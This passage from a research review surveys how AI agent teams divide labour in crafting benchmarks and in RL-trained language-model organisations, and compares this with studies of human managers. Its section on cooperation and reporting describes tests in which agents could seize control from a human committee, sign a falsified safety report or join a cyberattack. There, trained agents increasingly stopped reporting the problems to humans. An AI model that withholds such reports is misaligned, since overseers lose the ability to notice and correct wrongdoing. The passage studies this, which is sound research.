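The researchers also made decisions that a manager or a legal system would make in a human economy. Radke and colleagues put agents into teams, and Li and colleagues chose how many roles there could be. Fruit Market's rules determine who trades with whom and prevent theft. Johanson and colleagues point out that real trade relies on property rights and shared conventions, which their automatic swaps replace. Their agents learned to use a market that already worked, but didn't learn to create one when they could only drop fruit or hand it over.

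## What the large crafting benchmarks measure

Most of the worlds in these experiments are small and built for one purpose. The Coin Game, for example, lasts only 50 steps. Researchers also test teams in long crafting games inspired by Minecraft, where a good run takes thousands of steps. Agents have to find food, fight monsters and make better tools. Most of these games generate a new map for every episode.

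The large crafting benchmarks test whether a team can keep working together, and most score the team by counting achievements, such as collecting coal or making an iron sword. A team that divides its work well can still get a low score for other reasons, such as agents walking into lava, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the work was divided badly.

### How far a single player gets

The multi-agent games inherit the difficulty of the single-player games they extend. Craftax-Classic has one floor and 22 achievements, while the full version of Craftax has nine floors. According to *SCALAR* (2026), an agent must kill eight orcs on the first dungeon floor before it can go down to the next.

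Long training nearly solves the one-floor game. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent trained for 10 billion steps earned almost every achievement, though it found a diamond in only 35% of episodes. The nine-floor game is much harder. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), as of February 2026 no algorithm trained on it was known to have got past the first four floors.

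Programs written by AI coding agents have since reached deeper floors. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), an early program averaged about 80 points, roughly 35% of the maximum, and reached the last floor in 0.2% of runs. The researchers then improved the chance of getting from each floor to the next, which worked better than aiming directly for the last floor. Over eight descents, a 0.2% chance of reaching the last floor corresponds to about a 46% chance of completing each descent, and their target of reaching it in 50% of runs would require about 92%.

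### Craftax-MA: more agents, lower scores

Al Omari and colleagues created two multi-agent versions of the nine-floor game. In one, Craftax-MA, all the agents have the same abilities. The researchers trained teams with MAPPO, a standard method in which a critic receives the whole team's observations during training but each agent acts only on its own observations. Each team trained for a billion steps, and they ran every experiment with three random seeds.

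No team reached 15% of the maximum reward. Under a shared reward, the average reward per agent fell as the team grew. Credit assignment is one likely reason, because in a team of four equally productive agents, three quarters of each agent's reward comes from what the others did. Giving agents only their own rewards reduced the differences between team sizes but did not eliminate them. Agents in larger teams collected less food, water and stone, probably because they were competing for them.

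The scoring also discourages specialisation. Each agent earns a reward the first time it completes an achievement itself, so a team can get full marks only if every member completes every achievement. If one agent makes a pickaxe and mines for the other three, the team loses the points those three would have earned by making their own. A team's score in Craftax-MA therefore isn't evidence of how well it divides labour.

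### Craftax-Coop: a Miner, a Forager and a Warrior

Skilled people can finish Craftax alone, but Al Omari and colleagues designed Craftax-Coop to require teamwork by giving three agents different abilities.

| Role | What only this agent can do |
|---|---|
| Miner | Make pickaxes, make and place torches, place stone |
| Forager | Hunt animals, collect water, grow crops |
| Warrior | Make stone swords and better ones, collect bows, make arrows |

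The Warrior also does twice as much damage as the others. Agents can trade raw materials, food and water, but not finished tools. An agent that needs something broadcasts a request, which lasts ten steps, and a teammate at any distance can fulfill it. To make a diamond sword, for example, the Warrior has to ask the Miner for diamond. Agents can also revive dead teammates, and an episode ends only when all three are dead.

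These roles specify in advance much of what the manager in M3RL had to find out. No agent has to discover who can make a pickaxe or persuade the Miner to make one. The agents still have to decide what to do first and whom to supply, so Craftax-Coop tests how well they work within a division of labour that the designers chose.

### More trading, but a lower return

Al Omari and colleagues compared MAPPO with IPPO, in which each agent learns separately, and PQN, a form of Q-learning that runs many copies of the game at once. They again used a billion steps and three seeds. MAPPO teams traded most, followed by IPPO and then PQN. MAPPO teams also made the most stone swords, which require the Miner to give stone to the Warrior, while PQN teams made none. Yet MAPPO had the lowest final return of the three, although it had learned fastest at first.

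Trading can increase without raising the return because the game rewards only achievements, and each one only the first time it is reached in an episode. The first stone that the Miner hands over may lead to a sword and some points, but further stones earn nothing unless they lead to a new achievement. Requesting and giving also take up steps that the agents could use for something else. A team that trades stone well may still die of thirst, after which it can't earn anything more.

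The comparison shows that a count of cooperative acts is a poor measure of how well the team did. It doesn't show that trading made MAPPO worse. The three methods finished close together, and MAPPO's low return may have had nothing to do with how the agents cooperated. MAPPO used settings copied from single-agent training, and it ran fewer parallel copies of the game because it needed more memory.

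### Rewarding food and water

Most trained agents in Craftax-Coop died of hunger or thirst. To test whether delayed consequences were the cause, Al Omari and colleagues gave MAPPO teams an extra reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and took away 0.1 for each unit lost. Agents couldn't build up this reward by eating and drinking endlessly, because their stores are limited and every gain is followed by a loss of the same size.

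The timing of hunger helps explain why returns rose noticeably. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game built on Craftax-Coop, where an agent starts with nine points of food and loses one every 20 to 30 steps, so it can ignore food for about 200 steps before its health starts to fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for 13% of its value. Also, in Craftax-Coop, the agent that starves may be the Miner, even though the Forager should have found the food.

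The extra reward changed what the agents were trying to maximise, whereas the separate count of deliveries in M3RL did not. The researchers also had to notice that the agents were starving before they could add the reward.

Longer training helped much less. When Al Omari and colleagues extended MAPPO's training from one billion steps to five billion, the return rose by only 2% of the maximum. By the end of training, the team of agents reached the third of the nine levels in fewer than 2% of episodes. The results therefore show almost nothing about how the agents would share the work on the deeper levels.

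### Using other agents' tables

A different environment, also called Multi-Agent Craftax, uses the one-floor game to study social learning, or learning from what others do. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) trained four self-interested agents for 100 million steps. Each agent earned 1 point per achievement and gained or lost a small amount when its health changed.

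In one experiment, they placed trained experts beside a learner. They measured how much the learner gained from seeing the experts with

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

where E is an expert's average number of achievements, and the three A terms are the learner's averages when it could see the experts all the time, never, or only for the first 50 steps of each episode. The experts were always present, so the learner could use their tools even when it couldn't see them. This separates watching an expert from using what the expert has built.

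Seeing the experts made no clear difference. Learners averaged 14.44 achievements with experts in view, 14.68 when the experts disappeared after 50 steps, and 15.44 when they never saw them, which gives a CT of about −0.06. However, the experts themselves averaged only 15.84. Even if watching them had raised learners to their level, CT would have been only about 0.03, so there was little room for a benefit to show up in this test.

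The agents used one another's work. When four agents learned from scratch, an agent used a crafting table it had placed itself less than 10% of the time, compared with about 25% if it had chosen tables at random. The agents were also more likely than a lone agent to reach some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace. An agent can skip building a table when another agent has left one nearby, so the agents share some work without any agreement or trade.

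Ye and colleagues also tried giving the agents a shared reward and, separately, rewarding them for attacking each other. Each change lowered the number of achievements. A bonus for staying close together kept the agents in view of one another but lowered their other rewards, probably because they explored less.

### Racing to the first diamond

In the multi-agent version of Crafter, the game that Craftax-Classic reimplements, a team's only goal is to collect a diamond as soon as possible. In *LLM-Powered Decentralized Generative Agents with Adaptive Hierarchical Knowledge Graph for Cooperative Planning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested teams of GPT-4o agents, each with a memory organised around its goals, and measured the average number of steps until any agent found a diamond.

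| Agents | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | not applicable |
| 2 | 150 | 121 |
| 6 | 141 | 85 |

Extra agents helped only when they could exchange messages. Without messages, agents worked on the same job or went after the same resource. Results varied widely between the ten runs, so the evidence for a benefit is much stronger with six agents than with two.

The paper's headline figures are larger, at 63% fewer steps with two agents and 74% fewer with six. But the baseline for these figures is a single agent with only a basic memory, which took 335 steps and found a diamond in only 60% of its runs. Better memory alone cut the number of steps by 58%. Compared with a single agent that had the same memory as the teams, two agents took 14% fewer steps and six took 39% fewer.

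The time to the first diamond doesn't measure how much labour the agents use. Six agents that take 85 steps use about 510 agent-steps in total, compared with 140 for one agent. An employer who paid by the hour would prefer the single agent unless speed was worth a lot.

The researchers had also decided part of the division of labour. The first agent led and made the tools, each later agent helped the one before it, and the last eventually went to look for the diamond. The agents could choose when to switch goals, but the score doesn't measure how good those choices were. Yang and colleagues also report poor results for reinforcement-learning agents, but they trained them for only 1,000 episodes. *COOP²* (2026) describes a later multi-agent Crafter in which some tasks require several agents.

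### Cooking and building in Minecraft

MineCollab, from *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025), uses Minecraft itself. Teams of language-model agents cook meals, craft items and construct buildings from blueprints. The agents talk in ordinary language and choose from 47 ready-made commands, so they don't have to control every movement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, completed 64% of cooking tasks and 47% of crafting tasks. In construction it scored 36%, a measure of how closely the building matched the blueprint. None of these scores measures which agents did the work. In construction, agents sometimes destroyed a layer of blocks that a teammate had just placed.

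To test communication, White and colleagues hid some of the instructions. In one cooking variant, an agent might have to make a cake but have the recipe for a baked potato, while a teammate had the cake recipe. Performance fell by about 15% when agents had to explain detailed plans to each other. Some agents never asked for the missing plan, and others received it but didn't follow it.

The success rate fell from as much as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five, even though each agent had no more work to do. Agents duplicated work and competed for the furnace. Some of the decline may also come from the software, which allowed only two agents in a conversation at once and so made it harder for a larger team to agree on a plan.

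### Separating coordination from ordinary progress

Tessera and colleagues report more recent scores from their game ALEM, which extends Craftax-Coop with tasks that agents must do together. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step, and others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it soon afterwards. ALEM scores these tasks separately from ordinary achievements and counts each achievement once for the whole team, so specialising does not lower the score.

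Roles in ALEM are also less strict. A specialist always succeeds at its own job, but other agents can do it too, succeeding 70% of the time on the Easy setting, 40% on Medium and 10% on Hard. Researchers can therefore control how reliably agents cover for each other by changing the setting.

The table gives scores on Hard, as percentages of the maximum in each category. The language models had no training in the game.

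| Team of three | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Best trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

The researchers played Hard only once, for up to two hours. They completed 455 of the 10,000 steps, so their score is well below what people could achieve. Running the best training method for three billion steps raised the total to 18%. The language-model scores date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

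GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern as MAPPO in Craftax-Coop. Its teams traded most, averaging 48.9 trades per episode against 29.3 for Gemini, but did poorly on tasks that needed joint action. They also revived fallen teammates about half as often.

Stopping the agents from sending messages cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. This is compatible with MineCollab's finding that having to communicate made agents worse, because White and colleagues compared agents that had to explain a plan with agents that already had it. A team can communicate poorly and still do much better than it would without messages.

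Adding teammates can also lower scores on ordinary tasks. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, scored 12.8% when it played alone and 7.3% in a team on the Hard setting, even though an achievement by any of the three agents counted.

### Whether the scores measure allocation

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, created a benchmark, TickingCollabBench, in which success depends more directly on who does what. In one task, agents with different tools and speeds must mine blocks that vanish after a while. A good assignment has to take into account how long each agent needs to reach a block and dig it up. To check that a task needs a team, Yi and colleagues calculate

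N = time the fastest single agent needs for all the work ÷ time limit

If the best miner would need 90 seconds and the limit is 60, N is 1.5 and no agent can finish alone. The average N ranges from 1.11 to 1.42 across the three kinds of task. Teams with a central coordinator did better than teams that coordinated among themselves, but worse than a hand-written scheduler with full information. Language models also often failed in real time because they took too long to respond.

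| Benchmark | How agents get their jobs | Main score | Does it score allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-MA | Agents work it out | Achievements per agent | No |
| Craftax-Coop | Fixed roles | Total achievements | No, though the researchers also counted trades |
| Social-learning Craftax | Agents work it out | Achievements per agent | No, though it records whose tables agents use |
| Multi-agent Crafter | Mostly a preset order of helpers | Steps to first diamond | No |
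| MineCollab | Agents discuss it, within limits set by their materials | Tasks completed or match to blueprint | No |
| ALEM | Flexible roles | Team achievements, with coordination separate | Partly |
| TickingCollabBench | A coordinator or the agents decide | Success at the task | Only through the result |

ALEM comes closest, because Tessera and colleagues also report the share of role-related achievements that agents earned within their own roles. Averaged over the three settings, it was 59% for GPT-5.4, 52% for Gemini and 38% for the trained agents. This order is nearly the reverse of their overall scores, so keeping to one's role wasn't enough to do well. On Easy, agents acting outside their role still succeed 70% of the time, so doing a job may often be quicker than waiting for the specialist.

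A better test of allocation is to keep the same team and change who does what. Tessera and colleagues did this on Hard with a team of one Gemini and two Gemma models. The team scored 5.0% on coordination tasks with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% when they rotated the roles so that Gemini was the miner. They tested only one team, with ten episodes for each arrangement, and chose both arrangements themselves.

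## Language-model organisations trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the language models in the crafting benchmarks were not trained to work as a team. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train teams of language models on tasks closer to office work, such as building software or researching a company. The workers accept the tasks they are given, as in feudal hierarchies, so the manager's job is to decide how many workers to use, what each should do and when the work is finished.

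The most detailed experiment is *Avalon-M1* (November 2026), in which Iliyan Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents.

### A CEO that hires copies of itself

An agent called the CEO reads the task, writes a plan and decides which specialists to hire. It can employ up to eight at a time and can fire them. It gives each one a title (such as "Data Engineer"), a job description and a set of tools. The agents share files, post on a message board, send private messages and keep longer documents in an archive. Any agent can also read everything another agent has read or written.

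All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter language model. The researchers first trained it on 38,374 examples of another model's work. They then used reinforcement learning for 200 steps on tasks from 147 environments, which ranged from rewriting software libraries to betting on sport.

The agents have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so their roles have to come from somewhere else. A language model chooses its next action a with probability

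π(a | θ, c)

where θ stands for the weights and c for the context, which is all the text the agent is working from. θ is the same for every agent, but c is not. An agent whose context begins with instructions to test other people's code will probably run tests next, while one whose instructions are to write a chess engine will probably start writing. The difference grows as they work, because one context fills up with failed tests and the other with design decisions.

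Mao and Perrault's small language models, by contrast, formed roles in Cleanup only when each had some weights of its own. One likely reason is that nobody gave those agents different job descriptions. The Avalon model is also at least 30 times larger, which may make it better at following such descriptions.

### One result for every agent

The organisation's reward is the sum of what its agents earn during the task. For most tasks, training compares 16 attempts at the same task. As in Mao and Perrault's method, training makes everything the agents wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's reward was above average, and less likely if it was below average.

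Zarov and colleagues' method does not try to solve the credit assignment problem. As in M3RL, errors in assigning credit should tend to cancel out over many attempts, but that takes a lot of data. They needed large batches, starting with 200 groups of attempts per training step and later using up to 900. They doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

They also reduced an organisation's reward for each specialist it could have hired but didn't, with a hiring limit that varied from task to task. The penalty ensured that the model practised working in teams, but it also means the CEO's willingness to hire isn't evidence that hiring was worthwhile.

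### Why a deadline makes parallel work pay

A shared reward doesn't by itself favour working in parallel. A lone agent that takes a week to finish a program earns the same reward as a team of nine that finishes it sooner. The researchers therefore stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and counted only the reward earned by then. They mostly chose tasks where unfinished work still earns something, such as writing software that is scored by the share of tests it passes.

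Suppose a program has 12 equally important parts that each take an hour to write, and the time limit is two hours. A lone agent finishes two parts and earns 17% of the reward. Four agents that spend half an hour planning each have an hour and a half left to write, so together they do six hours of work and earn 50%. With a half-hour limit, the team would spend all its time planning and earn nothing, while the lone agent would have written half a part.

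Under the deadline, working faster raises the reward only when time is short. Two attempts that finish the whole program get the same reward, even if one takes half as long. In a typical training step, 35% to 50% of attempts ran until the deadline.

To describe what coordination costs, the researchers extended Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work can be shared among n agents, the time the team needs, relative to one agent, is

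τ = (1 − p) + p / (nφρ) + d

Here φ is the share of their time that agents spend on the task itself, ρ is the share of the parallel work that is useful, and d is any extra delay from coordinating. With p = 0.8 and nine agents, perfect teamwork would cut the time to 29% of what one agent needs. If φ is 0.7, ρ is 0.8 and d is 0.05, the time falls only to 41%.

The value of 0.7 for φ is realistic, because trained organisations that could hire eight specialists spent about 30% of their working time on coordination. Those that could hire only one spent 12%. The share of time spent on coordination rose more slowly than the number of colleagues, whereas it would have risen in proportion if every agent had to keep in touch with every other. The measurements fitted a model in which communication follows a reporting tree, although this result depends on counting use of the archive as coordination.

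The number of lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Growth was less than proportional partly because N excludes the CEO, who also did some of the work. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output.

### What changed during training

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, as a share of hires in software-building tasks | 1% | 11% |
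| Reviewing roles, as a share of hires | 13% | 26% |
| Attempts with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Software plans that split the work by component | 71% | 36% |
| Software plans with separate building, testing and review | 22% | 49% |
| Teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help another | 10% | about 60% |

Early in training, every specialist typically reported to the CEO and built one component. Later, the CEO more often hired a Lead Engineer, who wrote the central part of the program while others tested, reviewed or extended it. Lead roles also rose from about 2% to 8% of hires on EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering problems that the model had not trained on.

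Unlike typical middle managers, the leads made twice as many tool calls for producing work as other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Colleagues read the lead's record of its work instead of waiting for reports, and did so 15 times as often as they read another specialist's. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the "surgical team" described by the software engineer Fred Brooks, in which one person does the central work and the rest support them.

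Some of the reviews caught serious mistakes. In a mathematics task, one agent's proof relied on the claim that if you colour each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue, there must be two different numbers of the same colour whose sum also has that colour. A reviewer gave a counterexample, with 1, 2 and 4 in red and 3 and 5 in blue. The team submitted another agent's proof instead and got full marks. In a betting task, a reviewer found that a colleague's model lost 4.4% on data it hadn't been fitted to, and the CEO told the team to stop betting. Reviewers also made mistakes, such as counting three carbon atoms in a ring of four.

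Longer attempts leave more time for a review, so the rising time limit could explain part of the increase in peer review. It can't easily explain all of it, because the amount of review text that agents wrote and read per hour of activity also tripled.

It is unclear how much of the organisation the agents worked out themselves. The researchers supplied the CEO, the hiring tools and the message board, and language models already learn about company roles such as lead engineer from their pretraining text. Reinforcement learning shifted the agents towards particular arrangements, but the researchers did not test whether results got worse without the leads or reviewers.

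### How much the organisation adds

Zarov and colleagues tested the trained model as a single agent and as an organisation to find out whether organisations perform better. They added two controls. In one, a single agent couldn't submit its answer until it had written as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as the organisation with eight hires. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and a ninth copy of the model then chose one of their answers. The table gives percentage scores for some of the benchmarks.

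| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (finding obscure facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
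| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (fixing software) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

With eight hires, the organisation beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The large improvement in mathematical proofs came almost entirely from using more tokens, since a single agent given the same number of tokens scored nearly the same. Across the 12 benchmarks where the organisation did better, the single agent with equal tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain.

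The separate agents also scored within a point of the organisation on average. They did better at finding obscure facts, where one lucky search is enough and the answer is easy to recognise, but worse on professional tasks and research reports, where agents have to combine different pieces of work.

Organisations did not help on the coding benchmarks. Two hires seemed to help with fixing software, but the improvement was four more tasks solved on a test of only 51, with one attempt at each.

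Training seems to have been necessary for the organisation to help. When the researchers put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same organisation without this training, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, though this may have been because they were unfamiliar with the tools. The researchers also didn't have enough computing power to give a model the same amount of training only as a single agent, so nobody knows whether that would have produced a better model.

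### Faster for the same amount of work

The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. The single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long as the organisation with eight hires, and the eight separate agents took nearly twice as long. On average, a mathematical proof took the organisation 48 minutes and the single agent 132 minutes.

The researchers calculated these times to exclude delays from a busy computer cluster. They assumed that each agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, added the time its tools took, and counted only the longest chain of steps that had to run in sequence. To achieve these times, a user would need enough computing capacity to run all the agents at once.

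The organisation was also usually no faster than a single agent that could stop at any point. Compared with that agent, it wrote four to eight times as many tokens on most benchmarks and took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long. Its speed is therefore an advantage mainly when the extra tokens would be used anyway.

Longer tasks give a team more time to make up for a slow start. On EdgeBench, where agents could work for 12 hours, a single agent led at first because the organisations were still hiring and planning. Organisations with two and four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours and ended at 19.2 and 19.8 points out of 100, compared with 18.5 for the single agent and 18.1 for the organisation with eight hires. These differences are small, but they suggest that the largest team is not always the best.

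### Training only the manager

In Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a manager called the orchestrator learns to split a task into parts and create sub-agents to work on them, while the sub-agents' weights stay frozen (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). Kimi's announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

The developers froze the sub-agents to avoid the credit assignment problem and keep training stable. The orchestrator can then treat the sub-agents' answers as part of the environment, as M3RL's manager treated its rule-following workers. The drawback is that the sub-agents can't learn to work together better.

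During training, the orchestrator's reward was

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it may settle into doing everything itself, which the developers call serial collapse. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many useless sub-agents, so the second term rewards it for the share of sub-agents that finish their jobs. The last term measures how well the team did the task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the last term. These temporary rewards serve much the same purpose as the loan in M3RL, which kept the manager hiring until it had learned to benefit from it.

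The developers also limited how long the team could take. They divided each attempt into stages and counted

critical steps = Σ (manager's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

where the sum runs over the stages. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total work is 53 steps, but the stage counts as 31. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a small job changes nothing. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps cuts the count to 16, so the orchestrator has a reason to divide work evenly.

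With the swarm, K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many pieces of information, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

On BrowseComp, a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6% and the swarm scored 78.4%. Each sub-agent has its own context, so a large search doesn't fill up the orchestrator's. A single agent that discarded its old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, which is about four fifths of the swarm's improvement. The developers didn't report a test in which one agent used as many tokens as the swarm, so it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement comes from extra work.

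*Avalon-M1* shows that freezing the workers isn't necessary, at least with nine agents. It isn't known whether training every agent is better, because nobody has compared the two methods using the same model and tasks.

### Which decisions have a training signal

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) divides a manager's work into five decisions and surveys how researchers train each one. The survey covers 84 sources up to 4 May 2026, chosen for their relevance, so it may have missed some methods.

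| Decision | What would ideally train it | What existing methods use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start a worker | The result with the worker compared with the result without it | Bonuses for starting workers and for finished jobs, as in *Kimi K2.5* |
| Which worker gets the job | How well each candidate would have done | A central critic that judges the manager's choices |
| What agents tell one another | How much each message contributed | Estimates of what would have happened with a different message |
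| How to combine the results | Whether the combined result helps with the next decision | The team's result, sometimes with a bonus for useful parts |
| When to stop | The gain from one more step minus its cost | No method found |

It is difficult for a manager to learn whether to start a worker because it sees the result of only the option it chose. If it starts a worker and the team succeeds, the team might also have succeeded without that worker. In *Avalon-M1*, training compared 16 attempts that all had the same hiring limit, and a penalty discouraged the CEO from hiring fewer specialists. The CEO could therefore learn whom to hire, but had little opportunity to learn when to work alone.

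Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested how well current models decide whether to delegate work to sub-agents. They collected 166 office tasks, such as preparing a presentation on recent research papers, and judged that 89 needed sub-agents and 77 did not. They measured how often a model delegated unnecessarily, how often it failed to delegate when it should have, and how closely its sub-agents' jobs matched a plan the researchers had written.

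Ding and colleagues' overall score multiplies the match with the plan by the average benefit in success, speed and cost. A benefit of 50% means delegating was no better or worse than working alone, so a model that followed the plan perfectly but gained nothing would score 50%. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 24.6%. Delegating usually cost more. It made most of the open models faster and more successful, but made the two closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, slower and less successful. Requiring the manager to make a plan first led it to delegate too often. The score depends partly on the researchers' own view of a good plan, which favoured working in parallel wherever possible.

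Zhang found that existing systems stop when an outside check confirms the answer or when they reach a fixed limit. In *Avalon-M1*, published six months later, the CEO can end a task by giving a final answer, and training adjusts that choice along with everything else the CEO writes. Training therefore discourages the CEO from stopping before the work is good enough, but it does little to discourage unnecessary work before the deadline, because finishing early earns no extra reward. Zarov and colleagues mention that the developers of another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, subtract a time penalty from the team's reward, which would discourage such work.

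Designers can also write rules for some of these decisions instead of training agents to make them. In *AutoSwarm*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) prompt a model to plan a team before work starts, and let a job begin only after a reviewer has accepted the results it depends on. They report that their teams outperformed single agents in programming, financial analysis and a simulator of Minecraft crafting. Earlier teams had done much worse than single agents on Minecraft planning, so checking each result before passing it on may help when later steps depend on earlier ones.

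### Cooperation and reporting to humans

Agents trained on a shared reward don't necessarily cooperate in other situations. Zarov and colleagues tested the Avalon model at several points in training, in games where each agent had its own payoff. In a Stag Hunt for eight agents, hunting the stag succeeded only if at least six took part, while hunting a hare guaranteed a smaller reward. The share who chose the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. The agents expressed more worry that others wouldn't join in, but didn't talk more about their own interests. In another game, agents contributed to a common fund, and the share of their resources they gave fell from a peak of 81% to about 50%. When agents could punish those who gave little, the share stayed above 90% throughout training.

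The researchers also tested how the agents behaved when something was seriously wrong. In one scenario the agents could take control away from a human committee, in another they were pressured to sign a falsified safety report, and in a third other agents urged them to join a cyberattack. No agent took control or joined the attack at any stage of training, and at least 99% refused to sign the report.

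Reporting the problem to a human, however, fell at some point during training in each case. In the first scenario, a concern reached an independent inspector in every run early in training, but in at most 7% of runs from the middle of training onwards. In the cyberattack scenario, reports fell from 77% of runs to none. Reporting of the falsified document fell from 68% of agents to under 40%, then recovered. The difference between its early and final results was not statistically significant.

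For most of training, the agents still recognised that something was wrong, and usually considered reporting it. The researchers suggest that the agents reported less because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but they did not test this. They also had no similarly trained single agent for comparison, so the decline in reporting may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the collective reward.

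## What carries over to real organisations and deployed AI

How far results from simulated worlds apply to real workplaces depends partly on what good managers do. Economists have recently measured this by following managers across several teams, in a laboratory and in large companies.

### What good human managers do

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest human equivalent of the simulations. The researchers recruited 555 people and formed 728 groups of three, each with one manager and two workers. They randomly assigned each manager to four groups. Everyone in a group, including the manager, solved numerical, spatial or analytical problems, and the manager decided who worked on which subject. The group's score was the lowest of its three subject scores, so extra work on the strongest subject did not raise it. Managers could see how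 each worker had done on earlier tests, but during the task they had to ask which subject was lagging.

To separate management from problem-solving ability, the researchers predicted each group's score from its members' test results and measured how far each manager's groups scored above or below the prediction. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the group's score by 0.22 standard deviations. With the manager's own problem-solving included, the effect was 0.28. An equally large improvement in the workers' skills had about the same effect (0.27).

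Good managers more often started with the best assignment of people to subjects than other managers did, they noticed sooner when someone was working on a subject that was already well ahead, and their workers solved problems faster. When the researchers considered all three together, the starting assignment was least strongly linked to a manager's performance (0.14, against 0.35 for noticing wasted work and 0.38 for workers' speed).

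Allocation may not be the least important skill, despite this result, because moving someone off a subject that is ahead is also task allocation, as Weidmann and colleagues point out. The two allocation measures together explained about 15% of the differences between managers. Workers' speed, which the researchers attributed to motivation, explained another 15%. The figure for speed may be too high, because speed was measured from the same work that determined the group's score.

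Workers in M3RL always work at full speed, so their manager has no way to motivate them. The manager also never has to find the best assignment by eye. There are only six ways to give three people three different subjects, and a computer can check them all instantly, but people often missed the best one even with everyone's test scores in front of them. Groups whose managers always started with the best assignment scored half a standard deviation higher than groups whose managers never did.

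Among managers chosen by lottery, the best predictors of success were scores on a fluid intelligence test and on a resource-allocation game that rewards an intuitive grasp of who has the greatest relative advantage at which job. Groups led by people who had asked for the role scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower than groups with managers chosen by lottery, though this difference was only marginally significant.

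The allocation game also predicted performance in a South American grocery chain. Among 94 store managers, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation improvement in the manager's estimated effect on sales. The researchers also estimate that a manager one standard deviation better than average raises a store's sales by 25%. This second figure is less certain than the laboratory results because the company did not assign managers to stores at random, and the researchers used the same sales records to identify good managers and to measure their effect.

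### Moving people to jobs that suit them

*Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that allocation matters. Minni studied a consumer-goods multinational's personnel records from 2011 to 2021, covering more than 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers in about 100 countries. She classed 26% of the managers as "high-flyers" because they had become managers unusually young. The company regularly rotates managers between teams, so she could compare teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another.

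Seven years after gaining a high-flyer, workers had made 40% more sideways moves to other jobs in the company, such as from customer service to logistics, and earned 13% more. The pay rises seem to reflect better work, since the performance of field sales staff in 15 countries was 0.35 standard deviations higher three years after the change. Minni estimates that the sideways moves account for 64% of the increase in pay.

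She argues that motivation and monitoring can't explain these results, because workers whose high-flyer was replaced by an ordinary manager kept their gains. They presumably would have lost them if the high-flyer had only been making them work harder. The effects were also larger where there was a wider variety of jobs, and for younger workers, who were still finding out what they were good at.

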